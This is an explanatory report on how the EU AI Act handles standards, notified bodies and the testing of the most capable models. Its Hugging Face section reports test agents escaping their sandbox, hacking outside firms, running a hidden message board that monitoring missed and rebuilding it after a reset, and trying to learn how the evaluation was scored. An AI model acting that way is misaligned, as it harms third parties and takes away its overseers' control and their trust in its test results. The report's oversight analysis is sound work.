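Makers of regulated products must comply with both the AI Act and the law for their own product. A company that sells software for reading medical scans might have to test it once under the standards for medical devices and again under those for AI. The European Union's amending regulation therefore added a requirement to Article 40(2) that the Commission ask the standards organisations, "without undue delay", for standards or other documents that help companies comply with both laws at once. According to the recitals, these should reduce duplicate testing and paperwork, especially for small companies.

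The joint documents will probably come last, because they are supposed to build on harmonised standards already cited in the Official Journal. By mid-October 2026, only EN 18286 had reached that stage for the AI Act. Missing standards can also limit a manufacturer's choices. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If they leave even one requirement uncovered, such as robustness, the manufacturer cannot avoid the outside assessment.

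For cybersecurity, providers can get around the gap if their AI systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements, as many do. A system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as compliant with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, provided its declaration of conformity covers the relevant points. In July 2026 the legislators moved AI in machinery largely out of the AI Act and into the machinery law. Until the machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on the ones for the AI Act.

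### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, complained about the Commission's supervision of this process. The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission properly reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

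The campaigners' main charge was that a few large companies dominate the work. The European Commission replied by citing a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The survey is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Commission has no official figures of its own, the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the membership list there shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. A consultant who works for a large developer might count as independent. A headcount also does not show who has the time to write and defend a text over many meetings.

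The campaigners wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and apply rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission had a better argument against the last demand. Its expert groups exclude people with conflicts of interest, and the same rule would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, so the committee would lose much of the technical knowledge it needs. This is a good reason not to ban such people, but it does little to justify keeping their employers secret.

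Civil society groups have a place in the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits it with contributing to EN 18286 from the start. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a group on inclusiveness. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports on the committee's work for people who have no seat there.

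The obstacle is often money and time. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on all standards, not only those for AI, and gives the trade union confederation €366,000. The Commission says such grants offset most of the costs, but acknowledges that long procedures and high expenses still hinder these organisations. National standards bodies cast the final vote, so a group that has won support for its position at European level may still have to persuade several of them.

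Fundamental rights raise a different objection, because engineers can work out how to measure the gap between men's and women's scores in the CV tool, but no measurement can determine how large a gap the law should tolerate. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, called for laws with enough substance to leave standards bodies little discretion, and for an official check that new product laws do not delegate lawmaking to those bodies. The law professor Michael Veale told Euronews (2024) that standards on fundamental rights were being made "unaccountably and behind closed doors".

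In reply, the Commission points to its own review, the right of Parliament and member states to object, and the public enquiry. These safeguards can catch a bad standard, but only once the draft is complete or even after the standard is in force. The Commission also says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. Many thresholds could match a word as open as "appropriate". If the threshold is a political choice, it would fit more naturally in common specifications, because the Commission and the member states would be accountable for it.

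Readers have usually had to buy the standards. DIN sold even the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case brought by the campaign groups Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest requires free access to them. Euronews reported that lawyers argued the ruling would stop national bodies from selling these texts for large sums. Those sales help fund the standards system, and Veale wondered whether the Commission would start paying for standards, license them or publish them itself.

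The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited in the Official Journal. On that reading, the duty has applied to EN 18286 since October 2026, but drafts, minutes and experts' contributions can stay confidential. The Commission says that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Its argument fits the ruling, but it means that outsiders can read a standard free of charge only when it is too late to change it.

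### A taskforce for model evaluations

The Commission's request to JTC 21 covers high-risk systems but not general-purpose models, even though Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to use "standardised protocols" in their evaluations. In 2024 Paskov and colleagues, from the research organisation RAND and the think tank interface, pointed out that no standards for such evaluations existed. They proposed a permanent EU taskforce of vetted independent researchers to write them and keep them up to date.

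The taskforce would have promoted four qualities. Internal validity means that a result reflects the model's behaviour in the test and not a flaw in the method. External validity means that the result is also evidence of how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means that repeated tests under the same conditions give consistent results, and portability means that different organisations can easily run a test on their own equipment. The proposal cites Meta's tests of whether its Llama 3 model complied with harmful requests as an example of poor external validity. The tests did not account for users, who can cheaply remove the model's safeguards through further training.

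To support internal validity, the taskforce could have set rules for sample sizes, statistical significance and checks that a model has not already seen the test questions. These are largely the same details the CV test needed. But Paskov and colleagues warned that standards fixed for years could hold back a young field and even do harm, because models gain new abilities and test questions leak into training data. EN 18286 took a year to go from enquiry draft to citation, after several years of earlier committee work. A standard for testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks might be out of date before it reached the Official Journal.

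They suggested placing the taskforce in either the scientific panel, which is already tasked with helping to develop evaluation tools and methods, or the advisory forum, where the standards bodies have permanent seats. The EU does not appear to have set it up in either. The scientific panel keeps its more general task, and the Code of Practice now describes how its signatories should evaluate their models. Unlike a harmonised standard, however, the Code creates no presumption of conformity.

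## Third-party assessment of high-risk systems before sale

The company behind the CV tool can assess its own product, but the makers of some face-recognition systems and medical software will have to pay a notified body to assess theirs. A certificate from one body is valid in all 27 member states, so it is the closest thing in the AI Act to a common European test result. Its value depends on what the body examines and who checks the body.

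### When a provider needs an outside assessor

Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require third-party assessment by a notified body. Besides remote identification, these include systems that sort people by protected traits such as age or infer their emotions. Their providers can avoid using a notified body only by fully applying harmonised standards or common specifications. If a harmonised standard was published with a restriction, a provider that follows it still needs a notified body for the restricted part, according to Article 43 in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text.

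Most of these standards are late. If they are still missing on 2 December 2027, every company that brings a new biometric system to market will need a notified body. That would increase demand for assessors when there are very few.

If a system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, and private bodies have no role. The same office then has to approve the system and oversee it after sale, so it may be slow to find fault with its own certification.

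AI in products is high-risk only if it is itself the product or a safety component of it, and if the law covering that product requires a third-party assessment. In July 2026 the legislators narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless a failure would endanger health or safety. For example, software that detects a hand in a lift's closing door would be a safety component, but software that shortens waiting times for the lift normally would not.

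Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues at Germany's national accreditation body, which checks assessors' competence, mapped the procedures in all these product laws (*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, 2026). They found that the AI Act inherits the gaps in the product laws. For example, most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment even in the highest risk class, unless they are implants. Custom-made software that informs a life-or-death treatment decision could therefore avoid both assessment by a notified body and all the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The researchers called for an urgent correction, but the July amendments do not contain one.

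Manufacturers of some products may avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. On a strict reading of the original Act, AI in these products was not high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues argued against that reading, and the amended Article 43 supports them. It treats the AI as high-risk but still lets the manufacturer choose the assessment procedure.

### From application to certificate

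Suppose a company sells face recognition that football clubs use to spot banned fans at the stadium gates, and it has not fully applied the standards. It can choose any notified body in the EU that is competent for such systems. Under Annex VII, as published by the European Commission, its application must include:

- the documents on its quality management system;
- a list of the AI systems that this quality system covers, with the technical documentation for each;
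- a written declaration that it has not filed the same application with another notified body.

The declaration prevents the company from applying to three bodies at once and keeping the most favourable answer.

The body first decides whether the quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, the company must give it full access to the training and testing data, if necessary through a remote connection. The body can ask for more evidence or more tests, and it must carry out its own tests if the company's do not satisfy it.

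Suppose the company reports that its facial recognition system makes one false match per 10,000 visitors, or about four wrongly stopped fans at a game with 40,000 spectators (the numbers are invented). The assessment body notices that the company tested only sharp, well-lit portraits. It runs the system on images from stadium cameras in the rain and finds one false match per 2,000 visitors, or 20 wrongly stopped fans at the same game. Without its own test, the body would have certified an error rate that is a poor guide to how the system performs in a stadium.

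Annex VII does not require the notified body to run the system if it is satisfied with the documents. A certificate can therefore be valid in 27 countries even though nobody outside the company has tested the product. The body can request access to the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means of assessing the system, and it must give reasons for the request.

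If the system passes, the body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions. If it fails because of its training data, the company must retrain it before applying again. Companies can appeal against the body's decisions. A certificate lasts up to four years for biometric systems and five for AI in products, and the body can renew it after a reassessment.

The company must tell the assessment body about any change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. The body then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment. It must also audit the company periodically and may run further tests during these audits. If the system no longer complies and the company doesn't correct it in time, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate.

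Makers of regulated products follow the procedure in their own product law, with parts of Annex VII added. Jacobs and colleagues found that several of these procedures cover the product but not the manufacturer's quality management. They considered this unsuitable for AI, because its behaviour can change after sale and a single inspection cannot show how the company would respond. The Commission's 2025 proposal would have added a check of the quality system but removed the rules on examining the AI's documentation and testing the AI. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some products could then be approved on the basis of organisational checks alone. The legislators avoided this problem by requiring both checks in the adopted text, with continued surveillance afterwards.

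### How a company becomes a notified body

An assessment company applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires the company to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not offer consultancy services that could compromise its judgement. It needs permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI, and it must normally have liability insurance.

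Most applicants will probably prove their competence with a certificate from their national accreditation body, a public authority. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the European association of these bodies recommends using EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products, for Annex VII work. Applicants without accreditation can submit other evidence.

If the notifying authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it is not. If anyone objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides. If no one objects, the applicant can start work, and the Commission adds it to a public list.

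The notification must state which types of AI the body may assess. The European Union's amending regulation introduced a list of codes for this purpose, Annex XIV, which combines the field of use with the technology:

| Codes | What they describe | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | The product law that applies | Medical devices, toys, lifts |
| AIB | The biometric use | Remote identification, categorisation, emotion recognition |
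| AIH | The technology | Image and video processing, text processing, generative AI, agentic AI |

A body that assesses software for reading X-rays would need the codes for medical devices and image processing. If the manufacturer later added a language model that drafts the radiologist's report, the body would probably also need the code for generative AI, and it would have to repeat the whole notification procedure to extend its scope. The codes should prevent a body that specializes in pressure vessels from certifying a chatbot, but they are broad. A single code covers all generative AI systems, whether they write letters or give medical advice.

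Once a system has its certificate and the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, the provider can sell it throughout the EU. Finland, for example, cannot demand a second assessment just because a Portuguese body did the first, although the Finnish authority can still investigate the system after sale. The authority may have trouble reading the certificate, which only has to be in a language that authorities in the notified body's country understand.

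In exceptional cases, such as a threat to public security or health, a market surveillance authority can let a provider sell a biometric or other Annex III system before its assessment is complete. That permission is temporary and covers only the authority's own country. Other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object.

### The shortcut for existing bodies

Many future AI assessors already work as notified bodies for medical devices, lifts or other products. The July amendments let them submit a single application and undergo a unified assessment for both roles, but only if the relevant product law provides for this procedure. The amending regulation does not add the procedure to any product law, so it must come from other legislation. In a simpler improvement that applies immediately, a body that works under several product laws needs only one designation under the AI Act to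 cover them all.

Bodies already approved under a product law may assess AI in the products they cover before they are designated under the AI Act, but only if the authority that approved them has already checked their independence, competence and staff against the relevant parts of Article 31. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

The text is unclear about what happens on that day. Article 43 sets only a deadline for applying, which suggests a body can continue while its application is pending. The recitals, however, describe the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, it would expire six months before the high-risk rules for products begin on 2 August 2028. Manufacturers could use the transition to obtain certificates early, but a body still waiting for designation could not assess AI when the rules start to apply. The Commission should settle this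 well before 2028, because manufacturers need to know whether their usual assessor will be available.

### Few assessors, if any, by late 2026

By late 2026, probably few or no notified bodies had been designated under the AI Act. After Parliament and Council agreed on the amendments, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote that designation might not begin until early 2027. It complained that legislators had let almost two years pass without enabling national procedures. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies. Organisations seeking designation in those countries may have had nowhere to apply.

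Team-NB represents companies that want more time and simpler rules, all of them in the medical sector. An assessment body for biometric systems could in principle have moved faster. But the national authorities' delays affect every sector, and the codes that define a body's scope entered into force only on 27 July 2026.

Preparations had at least begun. In its 2025 proposal for the amendments, published on IPEX, the Commission announced guidelines on the competence and designation of assessors. The German testing organisation VDE describes a draft standard, prEN 18285, that sets out the phases of an assessment and the evidence for each requirement, so that different bodies apply Annex VII in the same way. Assessment before sale was also on the AI Board's agenda on 17 September, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026).

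### When Brussels commissions the assessment

If a system under the AI Office's sole supervision needs a third-party assessment, Article 75(1e) requires the provider to apply to the Commission instead of a notified body. A notified body still does the assessment, but on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can end the arrangement immediately if the work is inadequate. The provider pays the notified body directly.

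Few systems will take this route. The AI Office's power over systems built by the same developer as their underlying model does not cover regulated products, and nearly all other high-risk systems use internal control. The most likely case is a biometric function, for example if a large developer adds emotion recognition to its own voice assistant without fully applying the standards.

Very large online platforms and search engines could raise a harder case because the exclusion of regulated products does not apply to them. If such a search engine included a diagnostic tool that counted as a medical device, the AI Office would appear to be responsible for the AI assessment. But Article 43 makes that assessment part of the medical device procedure, in which the manufacturer chooses the assessment body. The regulation does not explain how to combine the AI Office's role with that procedure.

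In all other cases the provider normally chooses its own assessor. Under Article 75(1e) the Commission appears to make the choice, though the text doesn't state this explicitly. If so, an assessor could not win this work by being lenient with developers, but the company it assesses would still pay its fee.

### Providers choose and pay, 27 authorities supervise

A notified body that refuses many certificates may lose customers to one that refuses fewer. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with providers. Notified bodies also have reasons to be strict, since they could lose their designation and reputation in a scandal. The Act also requires them to inform other notified bodies of certificates they refuse or withdraw, so a company that fails in one country will find it harder to get certified in another.

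National supervision creates a further weakness because an assessor's certificates are valid in the other 26 countries even if its own country's authority checks it carelessly. The Commission can investigate a body whose competence is in doubt, and can suspend or withdraw its designation if the member state does not act. But someone first has to notice the problem, and objections to an accredited applicant must be raised within two weeks, which leaves little time to examine the applicant.

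Removing a poor assessor can also be difficult. If a body loses its designation, its properly issued certificates normally remain valid for nine months if the national authority sees no risk and another body takes responsibility for the systems. That second body must complete its own assessment within 12 months. If only a handful of bodies exist, they may all lack the capacity for the extra work, and an authority might then hesitate to withdraw a poor assessor's designation.

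### The medical device record

Medical devices offer the best evidence on how this arrangement works. In March 2010 French inspectors discovered that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of medical gel. By common estimates, 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system.

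According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the body's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. In that period they never inspected the business records or ordered a test of the implants. The court held that the law at the time did not generally require them to do either, or to make surprise visits, unless there was evidence that a device might not comply.

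PIP deceived its auditors, and the case shows how little announced visits and documents may reveal about a dishonest manufacturer. It does not prove that fees made TÜV Rheinland lenient. From 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states joined national authorities in examining notified bodies. The number of bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 to fewer than 60 within a few years. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 made joint assessments a normal part of designation and tightened the audits of manufacturers.

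| | Medical devices | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines an applicant body | The national authority and a joint team, normally one Commission expert and two from other member states | The national authority; others can only object afterwards |
| Audits of the manufacturer | At least every 12 months | "Periodic", with no set interval |
| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | Not required |

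The stricter medical rules will apply to AI in medical devices but not to face-recognition systems. For biometric systems, the EU has thus returned to something close to the supervision it had for medical devices before the PIP breast implant scandal, even though the AI Act is newer than the medical rules.

Stricter supervision contributed to a shortage of assessors. Every assessor had to apply again under the 2017 regulation. Applications opened in November 2017, the first designation followed in January 2019, and only about 20 assessors were ready when the regulation began to apply in May 2021. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission's proposal to extend the deadlines. About 17,000 older certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. In March 2023 the legislators gave manufacturers until the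 end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

The same could happen with AI. If applications open in early 2027 and the first designation again takes about 14 months, it will come in spring 2028, after the rules for biometric systems take effect and shortly before those for products do. Designation may be faster, because there is no compulsory joint assessment and existing bodies can reuse their documents. Far fewer biometric systems than medical devices are also likely to need a certificate. The risk is greater for medical AI, because its makers will depend on the same bodies that must finish the delayed device certificates by the end of 2028.

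A notified body could test a face-recognition system remotely, without warning and at little cost, while an auditor had to visit a factory or cut open an implant to find the wrong silicone. However, a provider can replace the model behind a certified product overnight, whereas PIP had to buy and store tonnes of silicone. A yearly visit could easily miss such a change, so the body would need to record exactly which version it assessed and periodically compare it with the one customers use.

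## Testing the most capable general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models test their own models, bring in outside evaluators for part of the work and report the results to the AI Office. No notified body certifies general-purpose models, but since 2 August 2026 the Office has had the power to demand access to a model and test it. Three weeks before that date, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. This led to the first major use of the rules, though lawyers disagree about whether they cover the break-in.

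### What Article 55 and the Code require

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The Article does not specify methods, so most providers rely on the Code of Practice, whose chapter on safety and security turns these four duties into ten commitments. A provider that has not signed the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

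The signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the list contained no Chinese developer.

For every new model, a signatory has to consider four kinds of systemic risk, including biological and similar attacks and harmful manipulation, and look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights. For each risk it identifies, it describes how the harm could come about, tests what the model could contribute, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with "risk tiers" it defined beforehand, mainly in terms of capabilities. For example, a tier might begin when a model can attack a well-defended network without human help. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards or keep the model off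 the market.

The Code also requires testers to try to bring out everything the model can do, as a determined attacker would, and to guard against a model that hides its abilities. The results must be valid and reproducible.

Besides its own tests, a signatory must have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model. It may skip them in two situations:

- The new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already been through the full assessment.
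- The provider searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception matters because few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks at this level. A provider that sets strict terms on confidentiality or pay could find no evaluator willing to accept them and still comply with the Code. After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model.

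The AI Office receives a safety report on each model by the time of its release. The report explains why the provider considers the risks acceptable, and it includes the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and any reports from external evaluators. The samples let officials check whether a test measured what the provider claims, but five are far too few to recalculate a score. A provider may send the full report up to 15 working days late if it supplies an interim one. It must update the report when the risks change significantly, and at least every six months for its most capable models.

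For serious incidents, the Code translates "without undue delay" into deadlines that start when the provider learns of its model's involvement:

| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

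### A biological threat, from scenario to decision

Chris Canal, whose firm EquiStamp evaluates AI models, worked with the EU and UK governments on their approach to AI regulation. He explained in Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* that researchers start with historical data on threats such as biological weapons. They then measure how much a model increases an attacker's capabilities and judge whether the increase creates a systemic risk to society.

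The evaluators draw the scenario from this history. If past groups failed because they lacked practical experience, they will ask whether a model could take the place of an experienced colleague. Evaluators call the help a model adds "uplift" and measure it against what people can already achieve with textbooks and a search engine, because a model that only repeats public information adds little.

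An inexpensive first test is a set of expert questions. A model that answers 110 of 200 questions correctly, gets 40 wrong and refuses 50 (invented numbers) scores 55% if refusals count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes for its GPT-6 Astra model. That is the cautious choice, because a model that refuses may still be able to answer, and someone may find a way round the refusal.

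A model that answers questions well may not help anyone in a laboratory, so evaluators can run a trial with people. They might give 120 science students a harmless practical task that needs similar skills, and let half of them use the model. If 15 of the 60 students without the model succeed, and 24 of the 60 with it, the success rate rises from 25% to 40%, an uplift of 15 percentage points. With groups this small, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +32 points.

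The trial did not prove any uplift, because the interval includes zero. It also did not rule out an uplift of 25 points, which could be where a provider's risk tier begins. From the same data, one provider could report "no significant uplift" and another could treat the model as potentially dangerous. The Code requires a safety margin for such uncertainty, but the provider chooses its size.

Testers also have to examine the safeguards, since the public will use a version trained to refuse dangerous requests. They try to get past the refusals with disguised or repeated requests. If they succeed easily, the provider has to judge the risk as if the safeguards were largely absent. It makes this judgment before deciding whether to release the model, strengthen the safeguards or hold it back.

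### What the Commission can demand

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties of model providers, which it exercises through the AI Office. A national authority that needs action against a provider has to ask the Commission. Under Article 89, the AI Office monitors whether providers comply with the Act and keep to the Code. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can alert the Office about particular models.

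The Commission normally begins with documents. Article 91 allows it to request the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If a company does not reply, the Commission can issue a new request and then fine the company, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff and has opened a tool for whistleblowers, McNeil reports. Staff may know of tests that were left out of a safety report.

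Before the Commission evaluates a model itself under Article 92, it must consult the AI Board. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure. The Commission's access can include the model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the provider's own employees can access. The Commission can also specify how fast the model must respond, so that a provider cannot obstruct a large test with a slow connection.

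It can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record them, where this is necessary to protect the tests' integrity and confidentiality. This helps keep the test questions out of the next model's training data.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. In judging their independence, it has to consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically exclude an expert. But the organisations with the most experience of testing these models often gained it by working for their developers, so the Commission may have to choose between more experienced testers and more independent ones.

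Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request risk reduction only if its own evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, so an AI Office that cannot test well would struggle to use this power. The Article sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, although that is a harsher step. As with AI systems, the Commission can make a provider's commitments binding.

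In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures before any formal proceedings. These can include an order that keeps a model off the market, which is the closest the EU comes to blocking a release. The Commission needs only initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, for example to health.

The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). It can do so if the provider breaks its duties, gives misleading information, refuses access or ignores a corrective measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Under *Article 101*, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

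### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment with limited internet access. According to OpenAI, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, the models used a great deal of computing power to find a way to the open internet, "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". They then broke into Hugging Face to help with the task. The OECD incident record *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and notes that OpenAI failed to detect it for days.

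Hugging Face caught the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests.

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters, summarises further details that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference in August. Many copies of the model were working on separate test runs. Some turned an internal tool for distributing software into a message board, where they shared ways of breaking out. OpenAI's monitoring missed this, and the activity came to light about two months later, when unusual traffic caused an outage. The company reset the board and closed the gaps, but a model that was still running rebuilt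 the board within two days.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Küsters says they wanted the solutions, but on both accounts they were trying to do well in the test.

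A test of hacking skills obviously belongs in the evaluations that Article 55 requires, but in this case the test caused the damage. A regime that requires more tests of dangerous capabilities must therefore also check where and how laboratories run them.

### The first requests and a possible investigation

The Commission was already in talks with both companies when its powers took effect. In late August it sent the first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the requests went to some developers of the most advanced models, but not to all, because the Commission had been in close contact with several for months. It asked them:

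- how they stop people or AI from stealing a model;
- how much access they give external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. According to Inside IT, Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among those that had received binding requests.

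By October the requests had become more pointed. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents supplied voluntarily by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. On 9 October Virkkunen met the scientific panel, which discussed loss-of-control incidents and the growing difficulty of monitoring models. The experts warned that leading laboratories had inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported.

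The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk's summary, it also asked about reports that new models were technically harder to monitor.

In early December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes the Commission as saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Four months after gaining the power to test models, the Commission was still relying on the companies' answers in this case. The Act provides for information requests before testing, but the replies cannot show whether a new test environment would hold, because someone would have to attack it to find out.

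Incident reports have raised similar doubts. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. It also filed a report about a disused German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring to exchange messages. A Commission spokesperson would not say when that report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the Act's deadline. The spokesperson said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and have to be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

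### The gap before release

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. Legislators wanted to protect research, and in 2024 they could reasonably assume that a model under test would affect nobody outside the laboratory.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act therefore cannot apply to these incidents. He told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an agent had been put into service by escaping (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Küsters similarly concludes that the duty to report incidents did not apply, because it covers providers of models on the market, whereas this model was unreleased and the test was internal. He considers the gap structural,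 since developers run the most demanding evaluations before release.

The Commission and others have proposed several ways around the exemption. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. That comparison is a better reason to want such a rule than evidence that the Act contains one. Article 2(8) depends on whether the model has reached the market, and makes no exception for accidents that affect the market. Its exception for "testing in real world conditions" does not cover an escape, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial.

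Virkkunen argues more broadly that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle, according to her comments to Reuters reported in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). The text gives her some support, because Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. "Development" would mean little if nothing before release counted. People familiar with the planned investigation similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under that theory, the company would be responsible for poor precautions, so the Commission would not have to prove that an escaped agent was "on the market".

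The incident involved both an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to International Security Journal's *OpenAI and Hugging Face detail AI-driven security incident*. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so its provider had to secure it and report serious incidents. This may offer a simpler route to a case, and it seems the firmest ground for one, because the exemption covers only work before release. The Commission would still have to show what the released model contributed to the attack.

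Another difficulty is that OpenAI's duties already applied when the break-in happened, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI could argue that it cannot be punished under a power that did not exist at the time. The Commission might answer that weak precautions continued into August. Time is not otherwise a problem, because the Commission has five years to impose a fine and each formal request restarts the clock, normally up to a limit of ten years, according to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

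The AI Office has no clear right to supervise a model that a company uses only internally, whatever a court decides about OpenAI. The Code partly fills this gap because signatories promise to assess risks before release, but the Office receives the safety report only when the model goes on sale. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents from earlier tests, through the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents involving test flights as well as certified aircraft.

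### Who may act as an external evaluator

The Code requires external evaluators to be qualified and independent. But a developer can influence evaluators it pays, as with notified bodies, and it also controls their access. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on both criteria. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. Evaluators should know the risk in question, have the skills to test for it, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

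Participants generally welcomed the proposal but asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. These criteria are the hard part, because a small non-profit with excellent testers may still depend on the goodwill of a developer that provides half its income. A score would at least let the AI Office discount a favourable result from a weak or dependent evaluator. The proposal reflects the Office's current views and is not binding.

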